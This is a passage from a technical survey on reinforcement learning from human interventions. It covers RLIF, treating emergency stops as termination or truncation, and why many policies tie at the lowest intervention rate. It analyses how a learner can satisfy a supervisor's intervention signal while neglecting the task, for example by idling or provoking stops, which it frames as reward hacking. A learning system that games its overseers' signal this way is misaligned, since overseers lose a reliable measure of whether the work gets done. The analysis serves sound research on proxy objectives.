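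The motive is that people can often see a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. Someone who cannot fit a peg into a tight hole with a joystick can still see that the robot arm has missed. A policy that copies this person's corrections also learns their clumsiness, whereas one that learns only to avoid being interrupted can become better at the task than the person, provided the person's judgement is good. Luo and colleagues cite a robot navigation system from 2020 as closely related. It trained a model to predict where a user would halt the robot and then steered away from those places. RLIF doesn't need such a model, and it can also use what the supervisor does after taking over.

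### Simulated supervisors and a real robot arm

To test whether a policy could surpass its supervisor, Luo and colleagues built simulated supervisors whose judgement and skill they could vary separately. Each has an expert policy π_exp, which acts after a takeover, and a value function Q_ref, which judges the learner's actions. The value function belongs to a reference policy π_ref, which may be much better than π_exp. The probability of an intervention is

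- β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ;
- 1 − β, otherwise.

The supervisor thus tolerates an action unless it is worse than the expert's by more than δ. With β = 0.95, the supervisor misses 5% of the bad actions and intervenes on 5% of the acceptable ones. In practice, the researchers used a relative threshold and made an intervention likely when the learner's action was worth less than 97% of the expert's. They compared this value-based supervisor with one that intervened at random. They acknowledge that the value-based model may not represent real people, and *Q-OIL* reports that common models of this kind do not match real intervention data.

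The table gives results for the strongest and weakest expert on each task. For the pen task, the numbers are success rates in per cent. For the other tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
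| Walking on two legs | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping on one leg | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With value-based interventions, RLIF performed far better than the weak experts, while the methods that copy the expert did not exceed them by much. RLIF's advantage shrinks when the expert is strong. On the walking task, a version of HG-DAgger in which the strongest expert had control 85% of the time scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

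The results with random interventions are harder to explain. If the supervisor intervenes with the same probability p at every step, the objective equals p/(1 − γ) for every policy, so it cannot favor one policy over another. RLIF nevertheless scored 75 on the hopping task with a weak expert and random interventions. This is likely because the buffer began with 50 trajectories of expert hopping, all with a reward of 0, while the policy's own runs received −1s at random. The critic would therefore have assigned higher values to actions like those in the demonstrations. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, some of RLIF's success with value-based interventions may also come from the demonstrations.

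A further experiment on the walking task varied the supervisor's judgement by changing the reference value function. With the weakest expert, RLIF scored 103 using the best reference function, 67 using one trained on data from a 60% policy, and 34 using one trained on data from a 10% policy. The expert's skill mattered much less, since replacing the weakest expert with the strongest raised the score only from 103 to 109 when the best reference function was used.

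A person also supervised a real robot arm, taking control with a 3D mouse whenever the arm seemed to be doing badly. The arm worked from camera images in episodes of at most five seconds, and training started with five mediocre demonstrations. The two tasks were to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. For the cloth task in particular, writing a reward by hand would have been difficult. After six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials with the peg. After seven rounds, it succeeded in 95% of the trials with the cloth. The experiment shows that the method can work with a real person, but with 20 trials per task and one experienced user, it doesn't show how much the results depend on the person.

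### What the theory guarantees

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an RLIF policy can fall short of the best policy, measured by the true task reward that the learner never sees. Let V*, V_ref, V_exp and V_RLIF be the expected true returns of the best policy, the reference policy, the expert and a policy that fully optimises the intervention reward. Then

V* − V_RLIF ≤ min{V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp} + δε/(1 − γ).

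The minimum is how far the better of the supervisor's two policies, the one that judges when to intervene and the one that acts, falls short of the optimal policy. The other term accounts for the supervisor's tolerance, since an action can be worse than the supervisor's by up to δ without drawing an intervention. The quantity ε is the share of states visited by the learned policy in which it acts differently from the expert, or the share in which it acts differently from the reference policy, whichever is larger. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up these small losses over the whole task. The corresponding bound for DAgger has V* − V_exp in place of the minimum, because DAgger has no separate judging policy to learn from.

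Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so no return can exceed 100. Let V* = 90, V_ref = 85, V_exp = 70, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.8. The last term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16. RLIF can then fall short of V* by at most 5 + 16 = 21, and DAgger by at most 20 + 16 = 36 if its ε is the same. This guarantees a return of at least 69 for RLIF and 54 for DAgger. RLIF has the better guarantee, but its policy may not be better in every case.

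The guaranteed 69 is still less than the expert's own 70. This follows from the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the supervisor would have no grounds to intervene against the expert. In the proof, the supervisor has grounds to intervene if an action is more than δ worse than the reference policy's, as judged by Q_ref, or more than δ worse than the expert's, as judged by the expert's own value function. An expert who meets this assumption loses at most δ per step relative to the reference policy, and so at most δ/(1 − γ) in total, which is 20 in the example. An expert who judges actions very well but performs them very badly can meet it only if δ is large, which makes the last term of the bound large too. The theorem therefore gives little support to the most striking results in the table, in which policies surpassed very weak experts by a wide margin.

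The simulated supervisors used a less strict test than the one in the proof. They compared the learner's action only with the expert's, so an exact copy of the 20% walker would have received only the 5% of interventions that came at random. A policy could therefore surpass this expert, but the intervention reward did not require it to, and many policies of different quality could have earned about the same reward. The demonstrations in the buffer are one thing that could have steered training towards the better policies.

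Both the simulations and the theorem assume that, in every state and for every kind of fault, the supervisor becomes much more likely to intervene when the value of the learner's action falls a fixed amount below that of a good alternative. Q_ref is an estimate of the true return, so the supervisor's judgement supplies information about the task reward that RLIF leaves out. A safety driver who reacts only to imminent collisions does not supply this information, because they would not react to a wrong turn, which may also greatly reduce value. Luo and colleagues also show that a learner should need no more samples to optimise the intervention reward than to solve the task with its true reward. That result concerns how fast the policy learns to avoid interventions and does not show that the supervisor intervenes for the right reasons.

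### How the penalty reaches earlier actions

In the near-collision, RLIF would put its −1 on the last tenth of a second before the driver braked, although the mistake came five seconds earlier. The critic carries the penalty back by temporal-difference learning, as in PVP4Real, but here the target for Q(s, a) includes the penalty:

−e + γV(s′).

Suppose the policy always holds its speed, the approach always ends in a takeover and no other intervention follows. The last action has a value of −1. The action before it has a reward of 0 but leads to a state worth −1, so its value is −0.99. The value is −0.90 one second before the last action and −0.61 five seconds before it. If easing off at that earlier point would prevent the takeover, easing off has a value of 0, and the policy learns to do it. Expert Intervention Learning doesn't link the value of one step to the value of the next in this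 way.

These updates may take a while because each one moves the penalty back by a single step. Moving it back five seconds takes a chain of about 50 updates. The buffer helps because the algorithm can reuse the same recorded approach repeatedly without anyone driving it again. On the real arm, Luo and colleagues made four updates for each step of experience.

The signal can also become very weak. Many approaches that start the same way end without a takeover because the slower vehicle turns off or speeds up. If only one in 20 ends in a takeover, holding speed five seconds before has a value of about −0.03, and the critic has to detect that difference despite its estimation errors.

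The penalty also shifts to later actions as the policy improves. Once the car has learned to ease off three seconds before the point where the driver would have taken over, holding speed five seconds before that point no longer leads to an intervention, and its value rises to 0. The penalty then falls on the last actions that could still have prevented the takeover. The objective does not favour slowing down earlier, unless the driver sometimes reacts earlier or the car cannot brake reliably at three seconds.

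An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows a similar gap between learning to avoid interventions and learning the task. They used a 6 × 6 grid, where they could calculate values exactly instead of estimating them with a neural network. RLIF learned the right actions along the path from start to goal, but its value function differed from the true one because it measured future interventions instead of the task reward.

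Engineers can also penalise earlier steps directly. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robot hands, penalises several steps before each intervention, with smaller penalties for earlier steps because they are less certain to have contributed. This gives the learner some information immediately, but like the window in Expert Intervention Learning, it can also mark harmless steps as bad. The method keeps a reward for completing the task and penalises only the first few interventions in an episode, so that repeated penalties do not outweigh the reward for success.

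Some methods use interventions as data without penalising them. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a robot receives a reward of 10 for completing the task and loses 0.05 on every other step. Training relies more on copying the human in states where the human's actions are reliable, and more on the critic's estimates elsewhere. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the HIL-SERL system stores corrective transitions with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. These approaches still need someone or something to judge when the task is complete, a requirement RLIF was meant to remove.

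### Whether a stop ends the episode

In RLIF, the run continues under human control after a takeover, so the data include what happened next. An emergency stop ends the recording, so engineers have to decide what future return the critic should use in place of the missing data.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. *Termination* means the task ended because of the state the agent reached, such as success or a crash. Nothing more can happen, so the value of the future is 0. *Truncation* means the task could have continued but recording stopped, usually because time ran out. The critic should then use its estimate of the final state's value, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed for episodes that a timer cuts short.

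For an emergency stop, the two choices give the critic different targets:

| Treatment of the stop | Critic's target |
|---|---|
| Termination | −e |
| Truncation | −e + γV(s′) |

Pronovost and colleagues argue for treating an intervention as truncation rather than termination, even though the robot really did stop. Their theory assumes that the supervisor's decisions do not alter how the world works, but under termination every intervention sends the system to a state from which nothing follows. The objective at the start of this section makes the same assumption, since it adds up φ over the whole task as though the system carried on after each intervention. With termination, the sum would include at most one intervention and omit everything after it.

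They also tested the effect of termination alone in Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft must land gently. Their training objective combined the intervention reward with a term that keeps the policy close to a prior policy. For this test they set the intervention reward to zero, so training should have left the prior policy mostly unchanged, but they still ended each episode at an intervention and marked it as terminal. The intervention rate fell anyway, and the success rate collapsed. The policy had learned to avoid interventions at the expense of landing, even though the reward did not penalize them.

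Suppose, for example, that the other rewards in training average 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, so the discounted future reward is about 10. If a stop is treated as truncation, with no penalty, the target still includes γV(s′) = 9.9, whereas if it is treated as termination, the target includes nothing for the future. Termination therefore lowers the target by 9.9, nearly ten times as much as RLIF's −1, and adding the −1 would make little difference. A weight that engineers had chosen to balance interventions against the prior policy would no longer control that balance.

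The effect reverses if the other rewards are negative. With a reward of −0.05 per step, a policy that never completes the task has a future return of about −5. If a stop is treated as termination and carries a penalty of only 1, that policy gets a higher return by provoking a stop. Termination can therefore make a policy avoid interventions too strongly or provoke them too often, depending on rewards that have nothing to do with the supervisor.

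*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately makes the future count for less after a safety violation. The simulated episode continues, but the algorithm multiplies the discount factor by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the violation gets worse. The paper's formula for this number is exp(−λc), so a violation of size c = 0.5 with λ = 1 reduces the value of everything afterwards by about 39%. Marking an emergency stop as terminal amounts to setting the number to 0. The paper's method lets engineers choose how large the reduction is, whereas a terminal flag in the training data removes all later value, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

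Truncation also has a weakness, because the critic must estimate the value of the state where the record stops. In the near-collision, the emergency-stop log would end with the car a few metres behind the slower vehicle. The critic could estimate the value of that state from other drives that continued with an equally small gap. If the driver always pressed the button by the time the gap got that small, there would be no such drives, and the neural network would have to extrapolate V(s′) from other states.

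## Why many policies avoid interventions equally well

Many policies can share the lowest possible intervention rate, and some of them may do the task far better than others. A learner may therefore reach that rate and still have a useless policy, even if it traces every intervention back to the action that caused it and handles stops correctly.

### A delivery robot with three options

A robot carries parcels from a dock to the offices in a building. At each decision it can deliver a parcel carefully, deliver one fast, or wait. Afterwards it is back at the dock with the same choice. A supervisor stops every fast delivery, because the robot passes too close to people, and otherwise does not intervene.

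| Action | True reward | Probability of a stop, φ |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver carefully | 1 | 0 |
| Deliver fast | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

A policy for this robot consists of three probabilities, p_C for careful delivery, p_F for fast delivery and p_W for waiting. The supervisor stops the robot on a share p_F of its decisions, and the average true reward is p_C + 0.5p_F. Any policy that mixes only careful delivery and waiting is never stopped, and its average true reward is p_C, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A robot that always delivers carefully therefore avoids interventions exactly as well as one that always waits at the dock.

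The objective can also favour the worse of two policies. If the robot switches from always delivering fast to always waiting, the stops disappear, but its true reward falls from 0.5 to 0. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that over all stationary stochastic policies (fixed rules that may choose actions at random), two reward functions avoid such reversals only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The intervention penalty and the true reward both vary across policies, and only the penalty treats careful delivery and waiting as equal, so a reversal must exist.

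Changing the reward for fast delivery would not remove the problem. Suppose fast delivery breaks parcels and has a true reward of −0.5, so that waiting has both a higher true reward and a lower stop rate. A robot that delivers carefully nine times in ten and fast the rest of the time has a true reward of 0.85 and a stop rate of 0.1. Replacing it with a robot that always waits would still lower both.

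*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises this definition as too restrictive, since a substitute reward passes only if it is equivalent to the true one. Skalse and colleagues also caution that a hackable pair of rewards may not lead to hacking in practice, because training may never reach the policies concerned. That is less reassuring for the tie between careful delivery and waiting, because training is meant to find those policies.

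### The occupancy measure

The delivery robot is easy to analyse because its stop rate is just one of its action probabilities. In most tasks, an action also changes which states come next, so the number of interventions depends on the action probabilities in a complicated way. The *occupancy measure* makes the relationship simple again. For a policy π it is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …],

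where the probabilities are those that result from following π. This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. The factor 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. With only one state, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the occupancy measure equals the action probabilities, so for the delivery robot it is simply (p_C, p_F, p_W).

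The *intervention rate* of a policy is

I(d) = the sum of φ(s, a) × d(s, a) over all states and actions,

and the expected discounted number of interventions is I(d)/(1 − γ). The true return has the same form, with r in place of φ. Both are linear in d. If one occupancy measure lies halfway between two others, its intervention rate and its true return do too.

An extra action shows how this works with more than one state. Suppose the robot can also take a ramp from the dock down to a loading yard, and the supervisor never stops it from doing so. The yard is full of forklifts, so whatever the robot does there, the supervisor stops it and someone carries it back to the dock. If the robot takes the ramp with probability q at each dock decision and spends a share x of its discounted time at the dock, it spends a share γqx in the yard. These shares add up to 1, so x = 1/(1 + γq). With γ = 0.99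 and q = 0.1, the robot spends about 9% of its time in the yard. If it otherwise delivers carefully or waits, its intervention rate is also about 9%, even though the supervisor never intervenes when it takes the ramp.

### Why the best policies form a face

An occupancy measure cannot be just any list of shares, because a robot can only be in the yard if it first took the ramp. In general, the time a policy spends in a state has to match the time it arrives there. For every state s′,

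(sum over a of d(s′, a)) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ × (sum over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads there. The shares also cannot be negative.

Every list of numbers that meets these conditions is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's probability of taking action a in state s is d(s, a) divided by the total share for s. If the policy never visits s, the total is zero and the division is impossible, but the policy's choice there doesn't affect d.

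With finitely many states and actions, these conditions are finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Because the shares lie between 0 and 1, the solutions are bounded and form a *convex polytope*, the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this argument for tasks of fixed length. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. The corners of the polytope correspond to deterministic policies. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) states this result for a closely related version that uses long-run averages instead of discounting.

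Averaging two occupancy measures is different from averaging two sets of action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a hallway that can go left or right. Averaging the measures of "always left" and "always right" means picking a direction once and sticking to it, whereas averaging the action probabilities means choosing again at every step. There is still a stationary policy with the averaged measure, but its action probabilities may differ from the averaged ones. For example, the policy halfway between "always deliver carefully" and "always take the ramp" takes the ramp at about a third of its dock decisions, not half, because the ramp-taking robot spends nearly half its time in the yard and so contributes only about half as many dock decisions to the average as the careful one.

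A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum on a *face*, which may be a corner, an edge, a larger flat piece or, if the function is constant, the whole polytope. The function has the same value everywhere on a flat slice, and as the slice moves towards lower values, the last part of the polytope it touches is this face. The intervention rate is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so the occupancy measures with the lowest achievable rate form a face, called the *minimal-intervention face*.

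Without the ramp, the delivery robot's polytope is a triangle with careful delivery, fast delivery and waiting at its corners. Each policy is a point in the triangle. The intervention rate falls from 1 at the fast corner to 0 everywhere on the opposite edge, which joins careful delivery to waiting. Lines of equal intervention rate run parallel to this edge. The edge is the minimal-intervention face, and the true reward falls steadily along it from 1 at one end to 0 at the other.

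*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) studies which losses select which faces, again for tasks of fixed length. In the triangle, the careful corner is the only minimiser if the supervisor stops careful deliveries less often than either of the other actions. The whole edge between careful delivery and waiting minimises interventions only if the supervisor stops those two actions equally often, and fast deliveries more often. Such ties are common because a supervisor who never stops tolerable actions gives them all the same stop probability, zero, whereas three probabilities picked at random would almost never tie exactly.

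### From one policy to almost all of them

The size of the face depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor knows a deterministic optimal policy and stops every departure from it, the robot can avoid interventions only by taking the optimal action in every state it reaches, which leaves one occupancy measure. More than one policy may have that measure, but they differ only in states that the robot never visits. In the delivery example, this supervisor would intervene to prevent both waiting and fast delivery, and the face would shrink from an edge to the corner for careful delivery. However, the supervisor must recognise the right action in every state, which is much harder for a person than noticing danger.

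At the other extreme, a supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state. If a task has 100 states, any of which may be the starting state, and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A quarter of them take the bad action, and the rest avoid interventions completely. The polytope has 100 × (4 − 1) = 300 dimensions, and the minimal-intervention face has 299. If interventions are purely random, as in one of the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the face is the whole polytope.

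The harm the ties can do depends on how much the true reward varies across the face, so counting policies or dimensions doesn't measure it. If 10⁶⁰ policies all deliver the parcels equally well, it makes no difference which one the learner finds.

### Actions that lead to an unavoidable intervention

Engineers cannot find the face by listing the actions that the supervisor stops. The supervisor never stops the robot at the ramp, but every policy that uses the ramp ends up in the yard, where an intervention is certain. A log that covered only the dock would therefore make the ramp look as acceptable as waiting.

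Pronovost and colleagues describe exactly what remains when all such actions are removed. They assume that at least one policy avoids every intervention. A state is *feasible* if some intervention-free policy visits it, and an action in that state is feasible if some intervention-free policy takes it there. They prove that any policy taking only feasible actions in feasible states avoids all interventions, and that every point on the minimal-intervention face comes from such a policy.

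The second half follows from the definition. No intervention-free policy ever takes an infeasible action, so the share of such an action is zero everywhere on the face. For the first half, suppose that a policy takes only feasible actions but reaches an infeasible state. At some point, a feasible action must have led from a feasible state to an infeasible one. Some intervention-free policy takes that action in that state, so it would sometimes reach the infeasible state too. This contradicts the definition, by which no intervention-free policy visits an infeasible state.

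The feasible states and actions therefore make up a smaller decision process, the *intervention-constrained decision process*. If φ and the transition probabilities are known, one can find it by pruning:

1. Delete every action that has any chance of an immediate intervention.
2. Delete every state that has no actions left.
3. Delete every action that has any chance of leading to a deleted state.
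4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes, then keep only the states that the system can still reach.

In the delivery example, this procedure first deletes fast delivery and everything the robot can do in the yard, then the yard itself, and then the ramp. Only careful delivery and waiting are left. Every policy in the smaller process has an intervention rate of zero, so the avoid-intervention objective is constant and the learner can't use it to choose between these policies. Any combination of feasible actions across states is also intervention-free. For example, the robot could deliver promptly to one floor and sit idle whenever it had a parcel for another.

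Pruning can remove an action even if the action rarely leads to a bad state. Suppose that one careful delivery in a thousand ends in a jammed lift, where the supervisor has to step in whatever the robot does. Careful delivery is then no longer feasible, and the only intervention-free policy is to wait at the dock forever. The face is now a single point, so the objective determines the robot's behaviour completely, but it selects the worst policy available. Always delivering carefully would lead to only about one intervention per thousand decisions. A self-driving car has the same problem on any road where other drivers sometimes make a takeover unavoidable. Its only policy without interventions may be to stay parked, if the safety driver allows that.

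### What the argument assumes

The case against relying on intervention avoidance alone has these steps:

1. The process has finitely many states and actions, and the learner may use any stationary stochastic policy, so the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope.
2. The probability of an intervention depends only on the current state and action, so the intervention rate is linear in the occupancy measure and is lowest on a face.
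3. Some policy avoids every intervention, so the face contains exactly the policies of the intervention-constrained process.
4. The true return varies across the face.
5. Therefore, minimising interventions does not determine how well the policy does the task.

Many systems choose randomly during training but always take the most probable action in use. Counting only deterministic policies reduces the polytope to its corners. The delivery robot can then no longer mix careful delivery with waiting, but the two still tie on avoiding interventions, and the gap in true reward is still 1. Allowing policies with memory does not change the polytope. The time such a policy spends in each state must still match how often it arrives there, so some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure.

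A neural network may be able to represent only some policies, and their occupancy measures need not form a convex set. This restriction might remove the problem by excluding waiting, or make it worse by excluding careful delivery. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the set of achievable occupancy measures is no longer a polytope with finitely many corners. But averaging two intervention-free occupancy measures still gives an intervention-free one, so the policies remain tied.

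Real supervisors also respond to what happened earlier. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor loses patience and stops it whenever it waits for the third time in a row. The probability that the supervisor stops a robot waiting at the dock now depends on how many times in a row it has waited, so the argument works again if the state includes that number. A robot that can count its waits can wait twice, deliver once and repeat. The supervisor never stops it, and its average reward is about 1/3. The lowest true reward on the face is now higher than it was with a patient supervisor, but the policies there are still not equally good, since their true reward ranges from about 1/3 to 1.

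If the robot's policy can't count its consecutive waits, it has to wait with some fixed probability, and unless that probability is zero, it will eventually wait three times in a row and be stopped. This limitation helps, because the robot can then avoid all interventions only by delivering carefully every time. However, the incentive is weak, because a robot that waits at random 10% of the time would be stopped only about once in 1,100 decisions.

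Slow reactions can be treated in the same way. For a five-step delay, the state must include the last five states and actions. With 100 states and four actions, that gives up to 400⁵, or about 10 trillion, combinations, too many to learn a separate value for each. Policies that never commit a fault still tie at avoiding interventions, because they never cause a delayed stop either.

If the supervisor accidentally presses the button on 2% of the steps where nothing is wrong, no policy has an intervention rate of zero, but many policies can still tie for the lowest rate. For the delivery robot, φ becomes 0.02 for careful delivery and for waiting, and stays at 1 for fast delivery. The lowest achievable rate rises to 0.02, and the policies on the same edge of the triangle still achieve it, because the minimisers of a linear function over the triangle form a face whether or not the minimum is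 zero.

The pruning procedure fails here because every action now has some chance of an intervention. Engineers can instead calculate each action's *advantage*. Here, this means the extra expected interventions from taking that action once instead of the best available one, if the robot afterwards avoids interventions as well as it can. Hidajat shows that in tasks of fixed length, a policy's expected interventions above the minimum equal the expected sum of the advantages of the actions it takes. The same result holds with discounting. A policy therefore minimises interventions exactly when every action it takes has zero advantage in the state where it takes it. In the original example without accidental stops, the ramp has an advantage of γ, or 0.99, because it leads to one certain intervention a step later. The zero-advantage actions again form a smaller decision process in which the learner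 can choose freely.

Accidental stops can break the tie if they affect some actions more than others. If the supervisor presses the button by mistake only when the robot is moving, φ is 0.02 for careful delivery and 0 for waiting, so always waiting becomes the unique minimiser. As with the jammed lift, the objective now has a single optimum, but it is the wrong policy.

The argument is not an objection to an intervention strategy whose face contains only good policies. How often real strategies have this property is an empirical question. The proofs also assume that φ is fixed, but a person may become more lenient or stricter as the robot changes. Each version of the supervisor then has its own face, and a policy on the old face may not be on the new one.

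### Harmless ties, scarce data and failed training

Most tasks have several equally good solutions. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent that can go around an obstacle in several ways, and its choice changes its visit counts but not its reward. If the delivery robot can reach an office by two corridors of the same length, the two routes are different points on the minimal-intervention face, and the learner may pick either. That tie is harmless, but the tie between careful delivery and waiting is not, because people need the parcels.

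Too little data can create a similar ambiguity, but a temporary one. Suppose the supervisor does object to waiting but stops it only once in a hundred times. There is a 37% chance of seeing no stops in 100 waits, and a 5% chance of seeing none in 300. Until a stop occurs, waiting looks exactly as safe as careful delivery. Enough data will reveal that only careful delivery minimises interventions.

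If the supervisor never interrupts the robot for waiting, more data won't show whether it should wait or deliver carefully. Suppose a second building has the same robot and the same kind of supervisor, but the robot's job there is to stand by for emergencies, so waiting has a true reward of 1 and careful delivery has a true reward of 0. Both supervisors stop only fast deliveries, so the two robots produce logs with the same statistical pattern, however long the engineers record. A method that learns from these logs alone has no basis for treating the robots differently. If it makes both deliver carefully with probability p and otherwise wait, the first robot falls short of its best possible reward by 1 − p and the second by p, so at least one falls short by 0.5 or more.

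Longer logs would still help the engineers learn other things, such as that the yard always leads to an intervention. But they need a different source of information to distinguish careful delivery from waiting. They might ask the supervisor to stop the robot when it idles, which would change φ.

Failed training also leaves a poor policy, but it can usually be detected because the intervention rate stays above the lowest achievable level. Better optimisation could have reduced the penalties of the Pong agents that kept forgetting what to avoid, but the robot that always waits already has the minimum penalty. A stronger algorithm would reach a minimal-intervention policy sooner, but would be no more likely to arrive at the careful one. Distinguishing success from idleness requires a measurement of the task itself, such as the number of parcels delivered, because both are consistent with a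 low intervention rate.

### The same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers found a closely related ambiguity in *inverse reinforcement learning* long before anyone trained policies to avoid interventions. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and it identifies degeneracy, the existence of many such rewards, as a key issue. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward cannot be identified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

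The triangle shows why. Suppose an observer sees the robot deliver carefully every time and assumes that this is optimal. The behaviour is consistent with any reward that gives careful delivery at least as much as either fast delivery or waiting. In the order (careful, fast, waiting), such rewards include (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9). They also include (0, 0, 0), under which every policy is optimal, and the intervention penalty (0, −1, 0). Even a perfect demonstration therefore does not rule out that the robot was only trying to avoid being stopped.

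Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe these sets using the same geometry as the minimal-intervention face. If the objective has no term besides the reward, an occupancy measure d is optimal for exactly the rewards in the *normal cone* at d, which are those under which no achievable occupancy measure has a higher return than d. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for this cone of rewards given an occupancy measure, while intervention avoidance looks for the face of occupancy measures that are optimal for the fixed reward −φ.

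*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who only wants an optimal policy does not need the exact reward, because any reward with the same optimal policies will do. A learner that inferred (1, 0, 0.9) would deliver carefully, just as it would under the true reward, (1, 0.5, 0). The mistake would affect its behaviour only if conditions changed. For example, if building work closed the careful route, the learner would wait when it should deliver fast. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, under some conditions on the regulariser, that optimal behaviour is guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics and new safety limits only if the reward is known up to a constant.

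Policies that require the fewest interventions can still behave differently from one another, so a robot can fail even when nothing has changed since training, including the building and the supervisor.

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a common response to ambiguous rewards is to add constraints or assumptions until the data determine a single reward. A learner that avoids interventions can narrow its choice of policy in the same way, for instance by staying close to its initial policy. For the delivery robot, this would favour careful delivery if the initial policy mostly delivered parcels, and waiting if it mostly sat at the dock.

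## What can select a good policy among those that avoid interventions

Every training algorithm that succeeds in minimising interventions ends with one policy on the minimal-intervention face, even if its designers had no preference among the policies there. Suppose the delivery robot initially delivers carefully with probability 0.6, delivers fast with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.1. Its supervisor still stops only fast deliveries.

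One learner halves the probability of an action whenever the supervisor stops it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The probability of fast delivery falls toward zero, while the probabilities of careful delivery and waiting keep their ratio of six to one, so the robot ends up delivering carefully about 86% of the time. Another learner estimates a value for each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Careful delivery and waiting both have a value of zero, so estimation errors, or the order of the actions in the code, determine which one it takes. A learner with a bonus for random behaviour ends up choosing each of the two half the time.

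When the selection among policies that avoid interventions is accidental, the result can be unpredictable. In Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues found that RLIF produced quite different policies across training runs, which they attribute to its underspecified objective. The alternative is to deliberately choose what selects the policy.

### Entropy and the prior policy as selectors

A common kind of selector is a *regulariser*, an extra term Ψ in the training objective that is lowest for some preferred kind of behaviour. The learner then minimises

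I(d) + ωΨ(d),

where I(d) is the intervention rate and the weight ω is a positive number.

RLIF's learning algorithm already contains a regulariser, a bonus for *entropy*. The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over the actions, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. Pronovost and colleagues propose penalising departures from the prior policy π₀ instead. They measure the departure in each state by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

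D_KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s)) = Σ π(a | s) log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)),

which is zero if the two policies choose alike and positive otherwise. Ψ is the average of this divergence over the states that the new policy visits.

With a very small weight, the regulariser acts purely as a tie-breaker. Let d_ω be the best occupancy measure for weight ω, and d any point on the minimal-intervention face. Since d_ω scores at least as well as d,

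I(d_ω) − I(d) ≤ ω × (Ψ(d) − Ψ(d_ω)).

Because Ψ is bounded, the right-hand side goes to zero as ω does, and the policy approaches the face. All points on the face have the same intervention rate, so the limit is the point with the lowest Ψ.

For the KL penalty, minimizing Ψ means maximizing the average of log π₀(a | s) plus the policy's entropy. It follows that, as ω goes to zero, the KL penalty has the same effect as ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus on the intervention-constrained process, with log π₀(a | s) as the reward (Theorem 1 of Pronovost and colleagues). Once the learner has ruled out everything that leads to an intervention, it therefore tries to do what π₀ would probably have done. With the entropy bonus alone, the reward on that process is zero, so the learner has no task left to do.

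On the delivery robot's face, only careful delivery and waiting remain. Entropy is highest when each has probability 0.5, which gives a true reward of 0.5. With the prior as selector, the rewards are log 0.6 = −0.51 for careful delivery and log 0.1 = −2.30 for waiting. The best policy keeps the prior's 6-to-1 ratio between them, so it delivers carefully with probability 0.6/0.7 = 0.857. If the prior probabilities are instead 0.1 for careful delivery, 0.3 for fast delivery and 0.6 for waiting, the same method gives a true reward of only 0.143.

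The selected policy behaves as the prior does when the supervisor does not stop it. This also holds for longer tasks if they have a fixed length, no discounting and no randomness in the environment. The selected policy then reproduces the prior's intervention-free runs in their original proportions. Engineers can roughly judge whether a prior will be a good selector by counting how many of its uninterrupted runs complete the task.

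In longer tasks, the entropy bonus makes the learner favor actions that lead to more choices later, even among actions with zero reward. Suppose one door leads to a room with one intervention-free action, another leads to a room with nine, and the task ends after that action. With little discounting, the learner takes the second door about 90% of the time, regardless of what the rooms contain.

### Larger weights

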